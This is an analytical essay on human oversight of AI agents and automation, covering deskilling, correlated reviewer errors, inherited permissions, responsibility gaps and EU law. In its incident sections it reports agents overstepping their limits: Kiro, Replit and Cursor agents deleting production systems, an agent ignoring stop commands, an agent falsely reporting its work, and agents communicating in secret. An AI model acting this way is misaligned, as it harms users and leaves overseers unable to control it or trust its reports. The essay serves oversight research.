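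The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, it is consistent with a fall in detection rate to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. This group's detection rate did not improve with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced group had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss. The study had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

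Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. The study has the same weakness, since the endoscopists could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Polish study also raises a problem for measuring augmentation. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it. The AI appears to help if only the two later rates are compared. If regular use of AI makes people worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same people with and without AI will overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may have happened in some earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy.

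### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take too many different sequences of actions for developers to test them all in advance, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. To do this well, she needs to pay attention, keep track of the agent's plan and know the subject. But the more work she delegates, the less often she looks for evidence, compares alternatives or solves problems herself. Her judgement deteriorates, and she relies more on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

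Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals from users, such as whether they approve an output. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer may count this as a success and train the system to produce more such summaries. Users would then have even less reason to check. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. A developer could reduce the risk by comparing approvals with an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

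There is still little evidence from agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research, and much of what they cite comes from older automation, chatbots or people's accounts of their own experience. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they could supervise an agent. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers is more direct evidence, but it concerns attention during one session. To show a loss of skill, researchers would need to test people's unassisted work and their catch rate before and after months of using agents, and compare the results with those of people who had not used agents.

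Another reply is that some skills stop mattering. An accounts clerk who can no longer add long columns of figures by hand has lost little, because she can notice a wrong invoice without doing so. Anthropic's data on coding sessions partly support this, since people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software professionals. But people who knew the subject of the task did much better than novices. So a person needs to keep the knowledge required to recognise a bad result or take over, which may be only a small part of the old job. She needs to keep much more if the organisation expects her to continue the work by hand when an agent fails.

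People may also gain new skills as supervisors, such as knowing which mistakes an agent tends to make, how to give it clear instructions and when to interrupt it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often than new ones, though the data do not show whether they stop more harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as easily as they did to search engines, because an agent acts for its users instead of giving them results to act on. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

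It is also unclear whether new supervisors can learn these skills without first doing the work themselves. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Many people who now supervise coding agents likewise learned to program without them. Studies of these people may therefore overestimate how well someone who has always worked with agents could oversee them.

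## When control is split among several people and agents

Even an attentive and skilled supervisor may control only part of a decision. A software change might pass from the manager who requests it to an engineer, an agent that writes the code, another agent that tests it, and a colleague who approves it. Each has only some of the facts and works with permissions that someone else granted. Each may also assume that another has checked the work. The engineer may submit the code without much thought because a colleague will read it, and the colleague may then skim it because it passed the tests. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too.

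### Correct parts that do not fit together

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when no person or agent understands the whole change. An online shop's software labels every order "active" or "cancelled". It uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers call off and for orders that the shop closes because the payment never arrived. The shop decides to label unpaid orders "expired" instead. One agent changes the shop's servers while another updates the code that outside apps use to read orders. If the agents work from different definitions of the labels, the apps may mishandle expired orders even if each change is correct by itself.

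The new label also raises questions that neither agent's task covers. A payment might arrive just after an order expires, and old records may not show why an order was closed. The people who run orders, payments and data analysis would have to settle these questions together, but someone who reviews only one agent's code has little reason to raise them.

Adding approvals doesn't necessarily fix this. Wang and Liu distinguish the number of approvals from the number of people with independent authority to accept a risk. Five reviewers may all answer to one manager who can overrule them. A safety officer is an independent check if nobody can normally override their refusal. The framework is theoretical, and Wang and Liu leave open whether organising work around it improves software.

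### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's own coding agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment running Cost Explorer, a service AWS customers use to track their spending. The service went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

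Most of the details come from a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's reply. Together, the accounts describe a chain with four links:

| Link | What happened | What could have prevented the outage |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role | It carried broader permissions than expected | A role limited to the engineer's normal work |
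| The assignment | Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions | Narrower permissions for the agent |
| The plan | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A smaller fix, or a person who rejected the plan |
| The sign-off | No second person had to approve the change | A colleague who recognised the danger |

Whoever set up the role may not have expected an agent to use it, and the engineer may have expected any dangerous change to need a colleague's approval. Each assumption would have been reasonable, and the outage happened only because all four links failed.

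In a statement of 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the Financial Times' claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

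This is mostly compatible with the newspaper's account. The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but might well have hesitated to do so just to fix a bug. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than having evidence that they are equally common.

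Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either the engineer approved this deletion or someone had changed the default and Kiro didn't ask. One AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that it didn't ask, but the public accounts don't establish which happened. Neither would be unusual. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report that during a week of sessions with Kiro's command-line version, users approved 97.1% of permission requests and had switched approvals off from the start in 13.4% of sessions.

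The accounts also differ slightly on why there was no second approval. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a two-person rule because it inherited the engineer's access, so a control meant to involve a second person relied on someone who was no longer making the decision. The Decoder reports that the engineers involved did not need the second approval that AWS normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the earlier rule had exceptions.

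The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the new rule covers access by agents. If an agent proposes a change and the engineer who started the agent approves it, the record may contain two names even though only one person has considered the change.

The last person to act on an error can also fail to stop it. In a statement of 11 March 2026 about outages at its online shop, Amazon described an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have caught the error only by checking the advice against another source. Amazon said that this was the only one of the incidents to involve AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone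 removed the reference before the meeting about them.

### Inherited permissions

An agent inherits permissions when it uses access granted to a person or for another purpose. Companies can limit this in several ways, but not all of them would have prevented the Kiro outage.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Could it have deleted the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the user's access | Everything the user can do | Yes |
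| Each service checks the user's rights | Nothing the user can't do | Yes, because the engineer's role allowed it |
| The agent has its own role | Only what that role allows | Only if the role allowed deletion |

Checking the user's rights solves a different problem, in which an agent has more access than the person using it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives the example of an agent shared by sales and finance staff. The agent passes on each user's department, and the database returns only the records that department may see. A sales employee therefore can't get finance records, even if someone tricks the agent into asking for them.

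Guidance from AWS recommends that agents also have identities separate from people's. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and should tell services who it is working for without using that person's credentials. Services can then allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. Suppose an engineer may read logs, edit code and delete environments, while a bug-fixing agent may only read logs and edit code. When the agent works for her, it can't delete environments. When it works for an intern who may only read logs, it can only read logs.

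Separate identities also make the records clearer. If an agent deletes the environment under an engineer's name, the log attributes the deletion to her. Even with a role created for agents, the log may not show which one acted if several share the role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview feature that lets AWS customers attribute each action to a specific agent in such cases. AWS announced a related service, IAM for Agents, about a year after the Kiro incident. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that the service will give agents their own verifiable identities, so they don't have to use an employee's permissions.

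Access can also be broader than the person who granted it realises. Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed the holder to delete live data. The agent deleted the company's production database and every backup stored at the same level in about nine seconds, which would have left a person on the loop almost no time to react.

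### An instruction that did not bind

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software platform Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze. Wang and colleagues report that the founder had repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes. After the deletion, the agent reported that it had acted without permission during an active freeze.

The founder's instruction was part of the model's input, but it did not change what the agent's commands could do. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A database set to block all deletions, by contrast, blocks them whatever the model concludes. If the founder had been able to remove the agent's write access, the freeze would have held even if the model had misunderstood it.

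Control here was split between the founder, who gave the instructions, and the platform, whose configuration determined what the agent could access. The founder had good reason to think the freeze was in force, since an employee given the same order would probably have obeyed it.

A limit binds an agent only if it is enforced outside the agent and covers the access the agent is using. The Replit freeze was not enforced outside the agent, and the two-person rule at AWS seems not to have covered the engineer's access, which the agent was using. In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that derives rules from a company's processes, security policies and past agent behaviour. According to inside-it.ch, it enforces these rules outside the agents' environment so that agents can't bypass them. Somebody still has to check that the derived rules are right, especially if past behaviour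 included unsafe shortcuts.

### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

The Kiro, Replit and PocketOS cases are among 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted into 12 failure modes. They started with 3,754 records from the public AIAAIC Repository and AI Incident Database, and kept incidents in which a deployed agent failed in its interaction with people who were using or encountering it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots.

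The researchers coded an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high. One incident can involve several modes, so the columns below add up to more than these totals.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | Customers took a policy invented by Cursor's AI support agent for an official statement |
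| | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Amazon created listings for independent retailers without their knowledge |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A user could not see which files an agent was removing until 15 years of family photos had gone |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Replit's agent changed a live system during a freeze |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | An OpenAI agent bought eggs when a journalist asked it to find cheap ones |
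| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | A website-building agent reversed an access check, and over 170 apps shipped with the flaw |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | An agent went on deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | An agent wiped a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |
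| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Customers gradually talked a vending agent into setting its prices to zero |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Kiro inherited an engineer's access |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver stopped supervising Autopilot before the Williston crash |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was typically a mistake in something a person read, such as the invented references in a Deloitte report for the Australian government. At high autonomy, the agent could build further work on the mistake. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but doesn't necessarily prevent failure.

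### What configuration determines

Wang and colleagues' main claim is that when an agent fails, what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the underlying model. In the egg purchase, for example, the agent had access to a payment card and spent about $31. The same model would have returned a list if it had only had permission to search.

A configuration can provide some of these abilities without the others. An alignment director at Meta could see an agent deleting her inbox, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

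Other people may have none of these abilities. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place when asked. The member had no relationship with the agent or its user, so they received no prompt to reject and could not stop the agent. Wang and colleagues note that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people.

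Wang and colleagues are clearly right that configuration matters, since an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it. Their stronger claim, that configuration shaped these failures more often than the model's competence did, is harder to establish from public incidents. The repositories don't record whether an agent had to stop for approval, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. The model also matters, because one that obeyed the freeze would have left the founder's database intact under the same configuration. Wang and colleagues suggest a better test, which would vary only the configuration and keep the model and task the same.

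The finding that every mode occurs at both levels also partly reflects their method, because they developed the modes from a collection in which nearly two-thirds of incidents involved low autonomy. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

### Publicity is not frequency

The counts include only failures that became public, so they don't measure how often failures happen. The 453 low-autonomy incidents don't show that low autonomy is more dangerous, because nobody knows how often each kind of system was used. Journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's strange declaration of love than a deleted test file, and companies rarely publicise mistakes they catch internally.

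The collection also omits some public incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had not selected, and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the sample is representative, the searches missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing categories. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so differences between the two autonomy levels may partly be differences between older and newer systems.

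### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied delegation from the user's perspective in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They looked at cases where an agent did a task in a way its user did not expect, even if the result was usable.

| | Wang and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public incident repositories | 163,487 Reddit posts, and a survey of 73 experienced users |
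| People affected | Anyone using or encountering the agent | The user who delegated the task |
| Failures found | 695 incidents | 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts |
| Categories | 12 modes in three stages | 23 categories in seven groups |
| Largest category | Boundary violation | Running on without progress |

The problems in the posts Mittal and colleagues studied are more routine. Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15.4% of instances, followed by ignored instructions (13.0%), departures from the expected course of work (11.5%) and false reports of what the agent had done (10.3%). The incident taxonomy has no separate category for wasted time and money, probably because they seldom make the news. The two studies overlap most on agents that exceed their authority. The Replit deletion, for example, would count in Mittal and colleagues' scheme as both an ignored instruction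 and a consequential action taken without asking.

The survey gives another reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is. Each participant read scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking of categories by Reddit reports was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by participants' experience (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Unprompted recall was no better a guide to experience. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it before seeing the scenarios.

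Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between a category's severity and its noticeability. They rated bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and giving sub-agents too much work or access, among other failures, as both serious and hard to notice. An agent can therefore pass its inherited permissions on to sub-agents without its user realising.

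These ratings are opinions about short scenarios, not measurements of what people detect, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. People may also judge a failure to be worse because it is hard to notice. Participants could report only the failures they knew about. Five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them, but some of the other 12 may have had this happen without noticing.

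Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies they described). This may work well for an agent that tends to overcomplicate its plans, but it is a poor remedy for destructive actions, as the Replit founder discovered. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, which would actually restrict what it can do.

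### Why extra checkers help less than expected

After an incident, companies often add another reviewer, as Amazon did. The benefit depends on how often both reviewers miss the same faulty change, as with the camera and the inspector on the circuit-board line. If each misses 10% of faulty changes and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%.

If 30% of each reviewer's misses share a cause, such as a misleading description that fools them both, then both reviewers miss the same 3% of faulty changes (0.30 × 0.10). Each also misses another 7% for separate reasons, and those misses coincide on about 0.5% of faulty changes (0.07 × 0.07). In total, both reviewers miss about 3.5% of faulty changes.

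Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause fools all of them.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all if misses are independent | Missed by all if 30% share a cause | Missed by all if 60% share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful if she makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. If she misses 30% of faulty changes independently of the first reviewer, the two together miss 3%. If she misses only 10% but shares 60% of those misses with the first, the two together miss 6.2%. Human and AI reviewers can also miss the same faults, as Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer did.

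Several AI reviewers built on one model are likely to be near the bottom right of the table. Because they have the same training, if one judges a command harmless, the rest probably will too. Running the reviewer five times can correct an occasional slip, but not a consistent misunderstanding. Giving each copy different instructions or information might make their errors less alike, though a company would have to test how much.

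The agent and its reviewer can also share a model. Kiro's optional automated reviewer, introduced in November 2026, runs on an Anthropic model. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) lists Anthropic's models among those that power Kiro. If the agent wrongly infers that a user wants to delete an environment, a reviewer built on the same or a similar model may make the same error.

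People would rarely get a chance to correct such a shared error. In a week of use inside Amazon, Kiro sent about 30% of actions to the automated reviewer, which passed about 2% of those on to a person. Fewer than one action in 100 therefore reached someone by this route. Giri and Raina recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts what commands can access once they run. A sandbox can also fail, but it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the request, so it is less likely to fail on the same actions as the reviewer.

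Using different models or separate agents doesn't guarantee independent decisions either, particularly if they can influence one another. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating.

Diffusion of responsibility reduces the benefit further, because reviewers may take less care when they know that someone else is checking. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of faulty changes. Two less careful reviewers who make mistakes independently are no better than that one reviewer if each misses about 32% (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10). If 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause that makes both miss the same change, the pair is no better once each misses about 24%.

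### When agents produce more than people can review

Extra checks also take time, which becomes scarcer as agents do more of the work. A company can run more copies of an agent within minutes, but Wang and Liu point out that its capacity to verify and integrate the results doesn't grow as fast.

In an invented example, a team has 800 minutes a day to review changes, and 5% of the changes are faulty. A reviewer misses 10% of the faulty changes when she has 20 minutes for each change, and 25% when she has 10. When two people review the same change, 30% of their misses share a cause.

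| Changes per day | Reviewers per change | Minutes per review | Share of faulty changes missed | Faulty changes that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 10 | 10.6% | 0.2 |
| 80 | 1 | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |

Requiring a second signature doesn't help here, because both reviewers have to hurry. When the number of changes doubles, five times as many faulty ones get through, or about one every working day instead of one a week, because there are twice as many faults to find and reviewers are less likely to catch each one.

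If the reviewers instead insist on 20 minutes per change, 40 unchecked changes pile up every day. Some will go out of date while they wait, because agents are still changing the code around them. Wang and Liu propose "verification backpressure", which slows the delegation of new work as unchecked changes build up. The team would then produce only as many changes as it could check, giving up some of the speed it hoped to gain from the agents.

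## Who answers for a shared decision

When several people and agents share control of a decision, it can be hard to tell who should answer for the result. Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, accepting blame for it or paying for the damage, and different people may have to do each. After the Kiro outage, for example, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, although the agent chose to delete the environment.

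### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. Operators who use it as specified accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently.
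3. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it can't improve without making some mistakes. Matthias also doubted that human supervisors could fill the responsibility gap. If a remote clinic uses software to detect cancer because it has no pathologist, it can't have a pathologist check every result.

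The third step is the weakest. A manufacturer that can't predict a particular mistake can still predict that its product will make some, and can decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for not warning buyers, but treats this as a separate question. The step also doesn't strictly apply to most current language models, because they don't keep training while people use them, though their behaviour is still hard to predict.

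Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible person. If we can't, he argues, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one. He may be right about blame, but the victim could still reasonably want an explanation or compensation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also reject the concept. They think the real problem is "control gaps", in which someone has less control over a system than they ought to have.

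### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises the opposite concern, that people readily find someone to blame and often choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and chosen to keep the reactor running.

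In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft of the same model.

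Elish attributes part of the problem to certification. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident then results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have failed.

The pilots and plant operators did make serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, and operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known it had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. Elish's few cases show how misplaced blame can arise, but not how common it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a more deliberate version, in which organisations add people to chains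 of AI agents merely to absorb liability.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

The first is **tracking**. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether its behaviour would change appropriately if the reasons or facts were different. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It was tracking the snow rather than the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

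The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition fails because no one person meets both requirements.

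An inspector who approves every board by reflex is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A system can also be under meaningful control while nobody is supervising it, if its designers and users prepared properly. This partly answers Matthias, since an organisation can prevent a responsibility gap by meeting both conditions before it deploys a system. It also addresses Elish's concern, because naming an operator as responsible doesn't satisfy either condition.

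### Objections to tracking and tracing

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what she wants, it is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and consider meaningful control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

One person's reasons can also conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a proposal that systems should track only good reasons. A self-driving car might then refuse to take a gambler to a casino, which seems too controlling. Under another proposal, a car follows its user's immediate wishes unless they conflict with a longer-term aim. It would let the user drive manually but take back control if she failed to slow down for an obstruction.

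Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons don't always settle a choice. Suppose one job applicant has more experience and another has more original ideas. Perhaps neither is better overall, but they aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly longer CV wouldn't make either one the better choice. If a hiring system scores them 81 and 79, the employer may not realise there was still a choice for a person to make.

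The difficulty with tracing is how much the responsible person has to understand. In a thought experiment that Kozlovski discusses, Herbert, a manager, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. He reasonably believes the system is fair, but it is biased against Black women. Herbert can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it recommended rejecting the applicant. Explanations from the system might help, though Santoni de Sio considers them neither necessary nor sufficient. Whoever tested and accredited the system may be better able to answer for it.

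AI agents make responsibility harder to trace because they take too many actions for anyone to review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people exercise control mainly before and after the agent acts. The user sets the agent's rules and values and specifies when it must ask her, then inspects the results and revises the rules. Under this proposal, she has to answer for harm even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. If her email agent reveals a colleague's unpublished results, for example, she owes that colleague an explanation.

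Having to explain a decision is less severe than being blamed for it, so it is easier to justify requiring an explanation from a user who was not at fault. But this seems fair only if the user can make the agent follow her rules, which the founder who told Replit's agent not to change anything could not do.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB published what the system recorded:

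| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
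| 0.2 | Began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary harsh braking, and it relied on the safety driver in emergencies. But the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

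The safety driver spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone, which, according to phone records, was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. If the driver had needed 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have covered 30 metres before braking. At the braking rate that police found possible on that road, it would have stopped in another 22 metres, about 22 metres short of the point of impact.

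The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked the video that could have shown whether operators were paying attention. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as further factors.

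Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's safety systems available during tests. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was convicted. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

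### How the three accounts fit the crash

Matthias's account fits the crash poorly. The failures investigators identified came mostly from design choices that Uber could have examined in advance, such as discarding the record of an object's movements, and didn't depend on anything the car had learned on the road.

Elish wrote before prosecutors charged the driver, but the outcome partly supports her concern, since the criminal law punished the nearest person and nobody at the company. However, Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading information. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. It therefore seems reasonable to hold her partly responsible, and the better complaint is that the criminal case left out Uber's contribution. The NTSB's report did not hold Uber responsible either, because the agency investigates causes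 and does not assign blame.

Tracking clearly failed, because the car did not respond as its designers and the public would have wanted when a person crossed the road. Tracing is less clear. The NTSB ruled out the driver's knowledge of the system as a factor, so she probably understood her job. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, then rarely checked whether she was doing it. These conditions show what Uber should have changed, but not how much blame each party deserves.

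### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. As far as is appropriate for the system, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
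- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

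These provisions cover much of what Elish's operators lacked, such as accurate information about the system. But most of them concern what an overseer is able to do. Uber's driver was able to take control at any time, and that did not prevent the crash. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors or explicitly require evidence that overseers stop them in practice.

The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

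### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

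Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign off each one. The guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a loan decision shared by two organisations. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

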